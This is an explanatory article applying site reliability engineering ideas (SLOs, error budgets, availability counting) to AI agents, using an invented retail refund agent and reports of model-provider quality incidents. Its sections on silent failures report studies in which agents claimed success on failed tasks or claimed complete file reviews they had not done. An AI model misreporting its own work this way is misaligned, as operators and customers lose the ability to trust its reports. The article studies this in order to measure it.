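# Error budgets for AI agents: applying site reliability engineering to agent failures

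## How service-level objectives and error budgets work in web operations

An error budget is the amount of failure that the operators of a web service agree to tolerate over a set period. While some of the budget remains, they keep making changes to the service, such as new features, settings and hardware. Once failures have used it up, they slow or stop these changes and work on reliability until the service is back within budget. Google developed the method for its own services and described it in a book in 2016, and many other organisations have since adopted it.

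An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as databases or payment systems. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from request to final outcome. Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much failure to tolerate and what to do when failures exceed that limit, as web operators had to before them. The operators' arithmetic applies to runs almost unchanged. Their reasons for tolerating failure apply less well, and seeing where they stop applying requires knowing what they were.

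### Indicators, objectives and agreements

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of running production services (the live systems that customers use) with software engineering methods and numerical reliability targets. It began at Google in 2003, when the company gave a software engineer a "Production Team" of seven to run, and it is now widely copied. That engineer defines SRE as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team" in *Introduction*, the first chapter of Google's 2016 book on SRE. SRE team members write programs to do what system administrators used to do by hand, and Google caps their operational work, such as tickets and on-call duty, at half their time.

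Teams measure a service against a numerical target with a service level indicator (SLI). Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of *The Site Reliability Workbook*, recommends using the ratio of good events to all events, though SLIs can take other forms. Examples are the share of web requests that succeed, the share of calls that finish within 100 milliseconds or, for a shop, the share of stock checks that draw on data less than ten minutes old. The ratio always runs from 0%, where nothing works, to 100%, where nothing is broken, so one set of tools can handle every indicator a team has.

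The service level objective (SLO) is the internal target for an SLI over a set period, called the window, such as 99.9% over 28 days. The window can roll, with each new day replacing the oldest, or it can follow the calendar and restart every month or quarter. Google has found a four-week rolling window a good general choice. If a long outage happens on the last day of a month, a rolling window still counts it the next day, when users still remember it. A window of whole weeks also always contains the same number of weekends, which matters where weekend traffic is different. Calendar windows fit business planning better, but halfway through a quarter a team doesn't know how many requests are still to come, and so can't know how many failures the quarter will allow.

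People often say SLA when they mean SLO. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract that promises customers a level of service and sets a penalty for missing it. *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of Google's 2016 book, distinguishes the two by what happens when the service misses its target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO. Google Search, for example, has no SLA with the public, although an outage still reduces Google's advertising revenue and hurts its reputation. Where a contract exists, Google suggests setting a stricter internal target than the advertised one, so that engineers have room to deal with a chronic problem before customers notice it. The error budget is based on this internal target, so a team that exceeds the budget loses some freedom to release but, with a sensible margin, has not yet broken any promise to a customer.

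### Two ways of counting availability

Availability is the share of time a service is up, or the share of requests that succeed. Operators describe high availability by the number of nines, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. When the 2016 book came out, the published target for Google's Compute Engine was 99.95%, or "three and a half nines". Google's *Availability Table* converts such percentages into permitted downtime, shown below for a 30-day period.

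| Availability | Nines | Downtime allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | two | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | three | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | four | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | five | 26 seconds |

Each extra nine divides the allowed downtime by ten. Three nines allows about 43 minutes a month, which is enough time for an engineer to receive an alert, find the fault and undo the change that caused it. Five nines allows only 26 seconds, less time than an engineer needs to read the alert, so the service has to repair itself.

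The table treats availability as a matter of time:

availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime)

That is the traditional definition, and for a single machine that is either on or off it works well. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, the chapter of the 2016 book that deals with error budgets, the company explains why it mostly does without it. Google's services run in many places at once, and its engineers isolate faults so that trouble in one place does not spread. At almost any moment a given service is therefore answering at least some of its traffic somewhere in the world. It is hardly ever simply "down", and a clock that starts only when everything stops would record next to nothing while a good many users were looking at error pages. So Google counts requests:

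availability = successful requests ÷ all requests

A system that receives 2.5 million requests in a day, with a daily target of 99.99%, may return 250 errors and still meet it.

Counting requests also gives more weight to outages that affect more people. Suppose a service receives 3 million requests in 28 days, or about 74 a minute on average, and fails completely for ten minutes. About 740 requests fail if traffic is average, but only about 74 fail late at night if traffic is a tenth of that, though both outages last ten minutes.

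The request-based measure also works for systems that do not run continuously and have no meaningful uptime, which matters for agents. Google gives the example of a batch job that periodically copies a customer database into a data warehouse. The team divides the number of records the job processed successfully by the total number it handled. The method requires only a unit of work and a clear criterion for when a unit has succeeded. An agent's run is a unit of work, but it is harder to say whether a run has a clear criterion for success.

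The request success rate gives every request the same weight, although, as Google admits, a failed sign-up by a new user is worse than a failed background check for new email. It also gives more weight to heavy users, since a customer who sends a thousand requests is counted a thousand times. Google still accepts it as a reasonable approximation in many cases. Teams that need more can sort requests into groups and set a separate SLO for each. The Workbook gives an example with 99.99% for paying customers and 99.9% for the rest.

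### The budget in numbers

The error budget is 100% minus the SLO. Multiplying it by the number of events in the window gives the number of failures allowed. In the Workbook's example, a service with a 99.9% SLO receives 3 million requests over four weeks, so its budget is 0.1% of 3 million, or 3,000 errors. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

The target determines how serious that outage is by this measure. With a 99% target, the budget would have been 30,000 errors and the outage would have used 5% of it. With a 99.99% target, the budget would have been 300 errors and the outage would have used five times that amount. The outage and its effect on users are the same in both cases. An error budget reflects an earlier decision about how much failure is acceptable, so percentages calculated from it are only as good as that decision.

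When there are few events, each failure uses a larger share of the error budget. In an invented example, a retailer's agent receives 20,000 refund requests in 28 days and leaves 20 unanswered. An availability SLO of 99.9% allows 20 unanswered requests, so the agent has used its whole budget. Each failure uses 5% of that budget, compared with about 0.03% for a single error in the Workbook's service. At 99.99%, the retailer could allow only two failures in the same period, and a brief network fault could use up the whole budget.

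The budget also lets a team compare different kinds of problems in one unit. The Workbook describes a mobile phone game whose servers received 3,663,253 requests in four weeks and answered 97.123% of them successfully. The team rounds this down to a first SLO of 97%, which allows 109,897 failures. A faulty release then produces errors for four hours before engineers withdraw it. The team counts 14,066 failed requests in the server logs, or 13% of the budget. In another incident, the machine that holds the game's database breaks down, and restoring the database from backups takes 20 hours. The team estimates that this outage causes 72,000 errors, or 65% of the budget.

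A single database failure is five times as bad as a single bad release. But the database server has failed once in five years, while the company has to withdraw two or three bad releases every year. Over time, bad releases use up roughly twice as much of the budget. The Workbook therefore advises fixing the release process first, though most people who had just lived through those 20 hours would probably have started with the database.

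### The case against 100%

Google argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for nearly every service, except for a few safety-critical devices. This is its reply to newcomers, who may object that nobody should plan to fail. Google gives several arguments for this position, some of which apply more broadly than others.

One reason not to aim for perfect reliability is cost. Google says that an improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one. Part of that is the cost of spare machines, and the rest is opportunity cost, because engineers working on reliability are not building features for customers. The benefit also shrinks with each improvement. Google gives the example of a service that brings in $1 million, with every request worth the same. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% saves 0.09% of requests, worth $900, so a team that pays more than that for the improvement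 loses money on it. Moving from 99.99% to 99.999% is worth only $90.

Another argument is that users cannot notice very small differences in reliability, because the phone or laptop, home network, internet provider and power grid between them and the service also fail. Google measured the background error rate of typical internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. It argues that a person whose smartphone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service that works 99.99% of the time from one that works 99.999% of the time. If the phone and service fail independently, that person gets through 98.990% of the time with the first service and 98.999% with the second.

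This argument is strong, but it applies only to missing responses. When a page fails to load, the user can't tell whether the server or their home wifi is at fault, and tries again. A refund paid to the wrong person can't be mistaken for a connection problem.

Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, a figure it repeats in its *Example Error Budget Policy*. This is a round number from a single company, but few people who have run a website would dispute that changes are a major cause of outages. If most outages come from changes, the surest way to avoid any failures is to stop making changes, including new features and security patches. The service would then stagnate and lose its customers. The Workbook adds that a team with a 100% target can only react to problems, because the service will inevitably fall short and each shortfall counts as a breach.

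A service can therefore be too reliable. Google aims to exceed its availability targets only slightly, and treats each target as both a minimum and a maximum. Another reason for the maximum is that users come to depend on the reliability they actually get, regardless of the published target. Chubby, an internal Google service, ran so well that its users began to count on more than Google had promised, so Google occasionally took it offline on purpose.

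Google treats how far below 100% to set an availability target as a business question. The answer depends on what level users will be happy with, what alternatives they have, and how their use would change at a different level. After Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower availability target than its products for businesses, because YouTube was still changing fast and new features mattered more.

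### Developers, operators and the release loop

Error budgets were a response to a conflict inside companies, where traditionally one group wrote the software and another kept it running. Managers judged developers by how quickly they delivered new features, so developers had a reason to release often. Operators were responsible for outages, most of which followed a release, so they had a reason to resist releases. The operators also didn't know how much care had gone into the code, and the developers didn't know how the live system was behaving.

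In Google's account, operators set up launch reviews, sometimes with a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers responded with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which did not need a review. Most teams eventually reached an informal balance on questions such as how much to test and how long to try a new version on a small share of traffic before releasing it to everyone. But nobody could show that the balance was a good one, and it might only have reflected which side negotiated better.

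The error budget replaces that running argument with a loop:

1. The product managers set an SLO for the quarter.
2. A monitoring system, which belongs to neither side of the quarrel, measures what the service actually achieves.
3. The teams subtract the failures so far from the failures that the SLO allows. What is left is the remaining budget.
4. While budget remains, developers may release. When it runs out, releases stop for a time, and the effort goes into testing and into making the system more resilient.

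Google illustrates the subtraction with a service that must answer 99.999% of its queries in a quarter. Its budget is a failure rate of 0.001%. A problem that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's expected queries to fail uses a fifth of the budget.

The crudest policy is to stop all releases when the budget reaches zero. Teams can also slow releases as the budget runs low, or roll back recent ones, and they can monitor the burn rate, which is how fast they are using the budget relative to the window. A budget set by calendar quarter resets in full on the first day of the next quarter, while one set over a rolling window recovers gradually as old failures drop out of the count.

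Google claims that the loop changes how developers behave. When the budget is nearly gone, they ask for more testing themselves, since another bad release would delay their next launch. When plenty remains, they can take risks without asking permission. Operators no longer aim for zero outages. Both groups want to use the budget to release features, and techniques that reduce the failures from each release, such as trying it on 1% of users, allow more releases within the same budget. Failures that nobody on the team caused, such as a broken network or a lost data centre, also count against the budget, on the principle that everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service up.

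Google's claim that the budget takes the politics out of these negotiations seems too strong, because a team that is having trouble launching can propose a looser SLO, which Google lists as a legitimate move. Somebody must also decide what the monitoring system counts and where, and a different rule would give a different budget. In the phone game, the engineers treat any response with a server-error code (a status number that begins with 5) as a failure and every other response as a success. They count at the load balancer, the component that spreads incoming requests across the servers, because the servers' own logs would not include requests that never reached a server. The method moves the bargaining to an earlier time, when there is no emergency, and makes both sides write down the result. This is very useful, but it still leaves plenty for people to disagree about at the start.

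### What an organisation has to agree first

For this reason the Workbook treats adoption as an organisational matter more than a technical one. It sets four conditions:

- All the stakeholders in the organisation have approved the SLOs as fit for the product.
- The people responsible for meeting the SLO have agreed that they can meet it under normal circumstances.
- The organisation has committed itself to using the error budget for decisions and priorities, and has put the commitment in writing in an error budget policy.
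- There is a process for refining the SLO.

Without these, according to Google, the SLO becomes just another reported figure. By giving their approval, product managers accept that performance below the target is bad enough to justify engineers' time. Developers accept that they will take steps to reduce the risk to users when the error budget is used up. The team that runs the service accepts that it can defend the target without extraordinary effort or burnout. If any of them will not agree to enforce the policy, this suggests that the SLO or the SLI is wrong, and they revise it. The target also needs an owner with the power to trade features against reliability. In a small company this may be the chief technology officer, and in a larger one it is usually the product manager.

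Error budgets work only if someone has the authority to stop a launch, and this is the condition most likely to be missing. Google concedes that developers may not accept a halt for the rest of a quarter unless their management imposes it.

The evidence for these practices is one company's experience. Google's chapters give reasons and worked examples, and they describe a practice that its engineers have used for years on very large systems. They do not compare teams that had error budgets with similar teams that had none. The arithmetic holds without such a comparison, but the claim that budgets make developers police themselves rests only on reports from people who designed the system and like it.

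### From the 2016 book to the 2026 edition

Google's case for error budgets appeared in the magazine *;login:* in August 2015 and reached a wide readership the next year in *Site Reliability Engineering: How Google Runs Production Systems*. The Workbook then added step-by-step instructions. On 12 October 2026, Beyer and Huska announced a new edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* for its tenth anniversary in *SRE book second edition*. InfoQ's *Ten Years On, Google Updates the SRE Book for the AI Era* (2026) describes the new edition as a complete rewrite that keeps the original emphasis on applying software engineering to operations.

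＠IT's *Googleが「SREの教科書」を10年ぶりに全面改訂 “システム運用の常識”はどう変わった？* (2026), a Japanese trade press report, relays Google's summary of what has changed since 2016. According to Google, teams then used basic availability figures and managed their error budgets by hand. They now set SLOs in several layers and from the user's point of view. Their alerts respond to how fast failures are consuming the budget, and software increasingly applies the error budget policy. Google says the basic principles have not changed.

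Some of these changes since 2016 were already in the Workbook. It recommended setting several grades of target for a single indicator, such as 90% of requests within 100 milliseconds and 99% within 400, and measuring whole "user journeys", such as finding a product, putting it in the basket and paying for it, instead of separate requests. Automatic enforcement is a bigger change. In the 2016 loop, people who had agreed on a rule looked at a number and halted their own releases. When software applies the rule, nobody is left to notice that the number is wrong, so a flaw in the SLI leads directly to a wrong decision.

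＠IT reports that in the new edition, Google makes SRE teams responsible for keeping AI systems reliable, including dealing with the uncertainty of their outputs, and for using AI in their own work, such as making a first diagnosis of an incident. In *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) introduce their chapter on safety engineering by asking what happens when a major outage occurs without any component failing. The chapter begins with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them.

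Google's *AI in SRE*, a paper about the AI agents the company is building to run its systems, counts SLOs and error budgets among the ideas that "remain the industry standard". Niall Richard Murphy, who helped edit both editions of the book, has been more doubtful. Writing for USENIX, the association that publishes *;login:*, he finds the model behind SLOs hard to use when success can't be adequately described as yes or no, and asks whether there is a more fundamental problem. He still calls SLOs critical to much of what SRE teams do.

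## Why uptime does not show whether an agent is right

From here on, the example is the retailer's agent that left 20 refund requests unanswered, and all figures are invented. The agent is a language model with access to the shop's order database and payment system. When a customer asks for a refund, it looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy, pays or declines the refund, and writes to tell the customer. The table shows how its 20,000 requests turned out.

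| Outcome (invented figures) | Requests | Share | Counts as available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 20 | 0.1% | No |
| Handled wrongly | 980 | 4.9% | Yes |
| Handled correctly | 19,000 | 95% | Yes |

The dashboard shows 99.9% availability, because 19,980 of the 20,000 requests got an answer. Correctness, the share of requests that got the right answer or action, is 95%. For every request that gets no answer, 49 get a wrong one. The agent makes 35 of these mistakes a day, but a manager who looks only at the dashboard would think something goes wrong less than once a day.

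Improving availability would hardly raise correctness. If engineers eliminated all 20 missing answers and the agent handled every one of those requests correctly, correctness would rise from 95% to 95.1%. If the agent handled all 20 wrongly, availability would still rise to 100%.

### What a status code records

Suppose a customer sends back a kettle from an order that also included a toaster, and the agent refunds the toaster. The order database returns the right order. The payment system confirms that the card exists and that the amount is no more than the customer paid, then issues the refund. The agent writes a confirmation, and the web server delivers it with status code 200, which means success. In the Workbook's phone game example, only codes that begin with 5 count as failures, so this run would count as a success. A run in which the agent confirms a refund without ever calling the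 payment system would also count as a success.

An agent can also hide errors that ordinary code would pass on. If the order database times out, a conventional program usually stops and returns an error code. An agent receives the error message as text, and the model generates a next step from it. The agent may try again, which is what the retailer wants, or answer the customer without the data, and the web server returns a success status (200) in both cases.

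SRE does not limit a team to this kind of indicator. Google lists correctness, quality, freshness, coverage and durability among the things an SLI can measure. It also separates an SLI's specification, the outcome that matters to users, from its implementation, which adds a way to measure that outcome. One specification can have several implementations. For example, a team can use either the server's log or code in the page itself to measure the share of home pages that load within 100 milliseconds. Code in the page measures something closer to what users experience, but it takes longer to build.

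For the refund agent, the specification might be the share of requests that the agent resolves as the returns policy requires. The dashboard implements this as the share of requests that did not end in a server error. The two differ by 980 requests.

The Workbook's advice makes this substitution easy. It recommends starting with indicators that need little engineering work, and status codes are already in the logs. Its table of suggested SLIs lists correctness only for pipelines, which take in records and put out changed ones. For services that respond to requests, it suggests availability, latency and quality, where quality means the share of responses that the service gave in full rather than in a reduced form. The phone game, for example, can give a reduced response by showing generic pictures when its store of user data is down. The text mentions that a request-driven service may also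 have a correctness SLI, but a team that copies the table rows for its type of service will end up without one.

### Why this was tolerable for conventional code

Many faults in conventional code raise an error. A lost connection, a missing file or a value of the wrong type usually stops the program, and the server returns a 5XX code. Programmers also add checks that raise errors, such as a rule that rejects any refund larger than the order. Monitoring status codes therefore detects many failures with almost no extra work.

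Uptime checks have never caught every error. A shop's software could round the tax wrongly for years and still return HTTP status 200, which means success, each time. But it would apply the same wrong rule to every order, so a tester who worked through one order by hand would find the fault, and one repair would fix it for everybody.

Neither of these protections carries over well to the refund agent. A language model produces fluent text whether or not its decision is right, and a wrong decision raises no error. The model also usually chooses its words partly at random, so two customers with identical cases can get different outcomes, and a correct test run is weaker evidence that the next run will be correct. The retailer should still keep fixed limits around the agent, such as a maximum payment, but these would not stop the toaster refund because they catch only mistakes that someone could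 write a rule against in advance.

### Machines that respond but err

Well before they had agents, operators had seen machines that kept responding but gave wrong results. In silent data corruption, hardware such as a processor produces a wrong result without signaling an error. Hochschild and colleagues at Google described such processors in *Cores that don't count* (2021) and reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. One core encrypted data incorrectly but could decrypt its own output, so a test that did both on that core would have passed, even though every other machine decrypted the data to gibberish.

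In the same year, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, by Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, traced missing files to a single core. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. Software that used such results as file sizes treated some files as empty and skipped them.

Cloud systems have a related problem called "gray failure". Huang and colleagues at Microsoft used the term in *Gray Failure* (2017) for components that are failing for the applications that use them, while the system's own failure detector reports them as healthy. For example, a server may still send its regular "I am alive" signal when it is too slow to do any useful work. The paper recommends bringing what the detector observes closer to what applications observe.

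That advice applies to the refund agent, whose dashboard detects failures poorly. Miscalculating processors are rare, and operators can take one out of service when they find it. But the refund agent's 980 wrong outcomes are part of its normal operation, and the agent has no single faulty part to remove.

### Reports of success on failed tasks

A retailer that distrusts status codes can't rely on the agent's own reports of success either if there are many silent failures, which are runs that end normally and report success although the outcome is wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often silent failures occur on tau2-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers. At the end of each run, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

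Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failed runs by the agent's closing message and found that the agent claimed success in 45% of those in airline and 47% of those in retail. In retail, 895 of 4,029 runs failed, so about one in ten of all retail runs ended with a false report of success. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it.

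These labels came from word patterns such as "successfully" or "all set", and a manual check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The patterns cannot distinguish a refund that never happened from one that went to the wrong card, because the closing message may be the same. Both are silent failures, but a retailer would fix them differently.

The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. Advani treats the link between independent checks and fewer false claims as a hypothesis, because only one setting allowed such checks and it had just 15 false claims. A customer awaiting a refund can also check, but perhaps only days later, when the money fails to arrive.

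In Advani's other test, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in personal apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success", whatever the outcome, so an SLI based on that field would have been 100% across finished runs. With the other two designs, 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that recorded a status recorded "success". Advani left out 3,120 runs that recorded nothing, so this figure is not a rate for all failures. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

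More capable models still misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, by giving them sets of files to review for purposes such as a security audit. All the tools worked, and the files fitted within each model's context window. The researchers compared each agent's report with the log of what it had opened. They counted a file as covered if at least one line found only in that file had reached the model.

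Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

An agent that falsely claims to have read a file can still reach the right conclusion if the file contained nothing important. Such claims could also be much less common for refunds than for reviews, because a refund takes a few lookups and a review may involve a long list of files. But a retailer that wants to know whether the agent consulted the returns policy should check the log of tool calls rather than the agent's summary.

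### When a provider's model gets worse

The refund agent runs on a model that another company operates, and the model's quality can fall while the service stays up. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had such incidents since August 2025.

| Period | Service | Fault | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Requests went to servers set up for longer inputs | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
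| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code | No figure |
| 25 August to 12 September 2025 | Claude Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | A compiler fault sometimes dropped the most probable next word | No figure |
| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code | Lower default reasoning effort | No figure |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code | Loss of earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | No figure |
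| 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code | An instruction to keep messages short | No figure |
| Mid-May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Worse performance for some users | No figure |
| 14 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Incomplete or malformed responses | No figure |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT, Pro and Thinking | Some turns went to a smaller model | About 3% of turns |

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's own report, is the best account of the company's three bugs in August and September 2025. One of them, a routing fault, began on 5 August and stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing sent far more requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour was on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports.

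The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server next time. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud platform, the share never exceeded 0.18%. Neither group could have learned much about its own service from an average over all requests.

Not every misrouted request got a bad answer, so this fault caused bad answers to at most 16% of requests in that hour. At the initial rate of 0.8%, the refund agent would have 160 misrouted requests in 28 days and would answer some of them wrongly. Those errors would be hard to pick out among the 980 mistakes the agent makes anyway, and its availability would still be 99.9%.

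Anthropic took about four weeks to recognise the problem. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but McAllister says that the company did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it opened an incident in the first week of September. In the log, the company thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

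In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation of why its tests had missed the fault. One reason was that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Another was that privacy rules restricted engineers' access to users' conversations. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

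Anthropic took only minutes to notice an ordinary outage. On 16 June 2026, the error rate of its Sonnet and Opus models rose to around 10% at 17:23 UTC, and at 17:29 the company announced that it was investigating. *Elevated errors across many models* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the errors ended at 19:20. The outage was easier to detect than the misrouting of August 2025 because monitoring software can count error codes, even though the error rate was lower than the share of requests misrouted in that month's worst hour.

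After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, including continuous ones on its live systems, but the next spring it again had trouble confirming what users were reporting. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code and related products, none of which affected Anthropic's API. When the company began investigating in early March 2026, neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first.

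In one deliberate change, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. This would have counted as an improvement on a latency SLI, and Anthropic reversed it after 34 days only because users complained.

Another change was meant to clear old reasoning from a session just once, after the session had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared old reasoning on every later turn, and the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

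Weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the instruction to keep messages short, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who says people notice drops in quality when they work with the agent directly, but "in automated pipelines they're silent until 3 tasks downstream". The refund agent is much closer to the automated case, since no employee reads its output as it works.

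OpenAI has published less detail. In October 2025 it investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported shifts in behaviour over time and several smaller problems, but no single large fault. Users can evidently be right that an agent has got worse even when no single bug explains the decline.

On 15 May 2026 the company was investigating reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users", according to Pingoru's copy of its status messages, *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (2026) reports that the head of Codex attributed a decline there to two bugs over the previous 48 hours. The malformed responses of 14 August lasted about ten and a half hours, and IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) lists them as a minor incident.

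The 3% figure for August 2026 is second-hand. It comes from a subscriber's post on OpenAI's forum, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, which says that OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed the fault. A customer whose request went to the smaller model would still have received an answer.

These are only the incidents that somebody noticed and a company confirmed, so we can't tell from them how often such incidents happen. In the two best-documented cases, users complained before the provider's tests found anything, so a customer can't rely on the provider to notice first.

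### What availability figures and contracts cover

Providers' public availability figures are too coarse to fill this gap. According to a note in OpenAI's status page entry *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026), the company's availability metrics combine all subscription tiers, models and error types, and an individual customer's availability may differ. If a model that received 5% of the traffic failed completely, the combined figure would still be 95%.

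What an SLA covers also depends on how the contract defines downtime. If only server errors count, a misrouted request that gets a poor answer counts as uptime, and so does each of the refund agent's 980 mistakes. The retailer would have no claim for any of them, even if the provider had promised 99.99% uptime. Before relying on such a promise, a customer should find out which responses count as errors, whether slow responses count, and over what period the provider calculates the percentage.

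A service-level agreement (SLA) could in principle cover more than uptime. Jouneaux and Cabot (2025), in *AgentSLA*, found no existing formal language for writing SLAs for AI agents and proposed one. Correctness is among the qualities they list for such agreements. Each metric has an uncertainty value because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. The language can also express drift, the change in a metric from one period to the next. A drift term might have applied to Sonnet 4 in August 2025 if anyone had been measuring the relevant metric.

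The worked example in *AgentSLA* sets a target of less than one second, on average, before the first piece of text appears. Speed is easy to put in a contract because both sides can measure it. A model provider cannot easily promise correct refunds, because it does not write the returns policy and cannot compare a payment with the returned parcel. The retailer can do both, so it has to define a correct refund itself.

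## Deciding what counts as a failed run

A 95% correctness rate means little until the retailer has written down what makes a run correct. Two managers could look at the same 20,000 refund requests and report different rates because one counted tool calls and the other counted customers, or because they disagreed about how to count requests that the agent passed to staff. *Day 23｜SLA 與 SLO 設計* (Fngi, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial on monitoring agents, gives the example of a 90% target for task success, which is meaningless if the provider and the customer define success differently.

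### Tool calls, runs and journeys

Tool calls are the easiest unit to count because the log records a result for each one, but a run can fail even when all its calls succeed. Suppose the refund agent makes four calls in a typical run, one for each step from looking up the order to sending the message, or about 80,000 calls for the retailer in 28 days. When the agent refunded the toaster instead of the kettle, all four calls succeeded, but the run failed. Calls can also fail in runs that succeed. If the order database times out 800 times and the agent's second attempt always works, about 1% of calls fail, but every customer still gets the right refund.

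Counting calls also gives more weight to long runs. An agent that gets stuck and looks up the same order fifty times adds fifty successes to the total. The same call-level success rate can also correspond to very different results for customers. If each call is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a run needs every call to be right, then 96% of four-call runs succeed but only 82% of twenty-call runs do. Engineers need call-level figures to find out why a run failed, but those figures are a poor basis for an error budget.

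Runs are a better basis, but judging each one separately can miss problems that occur between runs. Suppose a customer asks three times in a week where their money is, and each time the agent correctly answers that the payment is pending. All three runs look fine, but the payment never arrives. The failure is visible only when the customer's whole journey is tracked, from the first request to the money reaching the card.

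Journeys are harder to measure than runs. Google warns that logs often can't show whether a shopper failed at the third step or just got distracted. The retailer has the same difficulty when a customer never sends the photo the agent asked for. Refund journeys also last days. It is more practical to base the budget on runs and separately track how many customers have to ask again.

When several agents share a task, the run has to include all of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. None of them could have made the payment alone, so testing each agent separately would miss what they can do together.

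Makers of monitoring software are starting to collect data in units larger than a single call. Grafana Labs' *Say goodbye to black-box agents with Agent Observability* (2026) announced "agent sessions" as a fifth kind of data in the company's cloud service, alongside metrics, logs, traces and profiles. *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?*, which the company published in September 2026, explains that users can choose whether a model grader (an AI model that judges another model's work) scores a conversation, a single message or one tool call.

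### Records, rules and satisfaction

Once the retailer has chosen the run as its unit, it needs a test of success. It can check whether the order and payment records end up correct, whether the agent followed its rules, or whether the customer is satisfied. These tests often give different results, as some invented cases illustrate.

| What happens | Records correct? | Rules followed? | Customer satisfied? |
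|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds a returned kettle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent declines a refund because the return period is over | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The agent refunds a kettle that the customer kept | No | No | Yes |
| The agent refunds a returned kettle without checking that it arrived | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent refunds a returned kettle but puts another customer's address in the message | Yes | No | Perhaps |
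| The agent follows the procedure, but the payment system loses the payment | No | Yes | No |

Checking the final state of the records is the most objective test, and a program can often do it. But the message to the customer isn't part of those records, so this test misses the address in the fifth case. Checking the log against the rules would detect the address, and also the kettle that the agent got right by luck, but not the lost payment.

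User satisfaction is an unreliable test of whether an agent's refund run failed, because the customer and the company have opposing interests. Customers have no reason to complain when the agent pays them money they aren't owed, and they are likely to complain even when it rightly declines a claim. Google sets SLOs at the level where almost all users should be happy with the service, which works for a web page because the owner and the visitor both want the page to load.

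The retailer should therefore require correct records and compliance with the rules, and use complaints to check the indicator. Google suggests comparing the number of support tickets each day with the share of the error budget lost that day. In its example, one day had 40 tickets and no budget loss, while another had five tickets and a loss of 10%. Many tickets with no budget loss would worry the retailer more, because this suggests that the indicator is missing something customers care about.

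### Refusals and handovers

Fngi points out that an agent that only ever apologised that it couldn't help would be 100% available. But the refund agent is right to refuse when the returns policy rules out a refund, or when someone asks for another customer's details. Hsu and colleagues call for testing whether an agent halts, refuses or escalates, as its operator has specified, when it receives a request outside its assessed field. Refusals therefore need to be checked against the policy, just as payments do.

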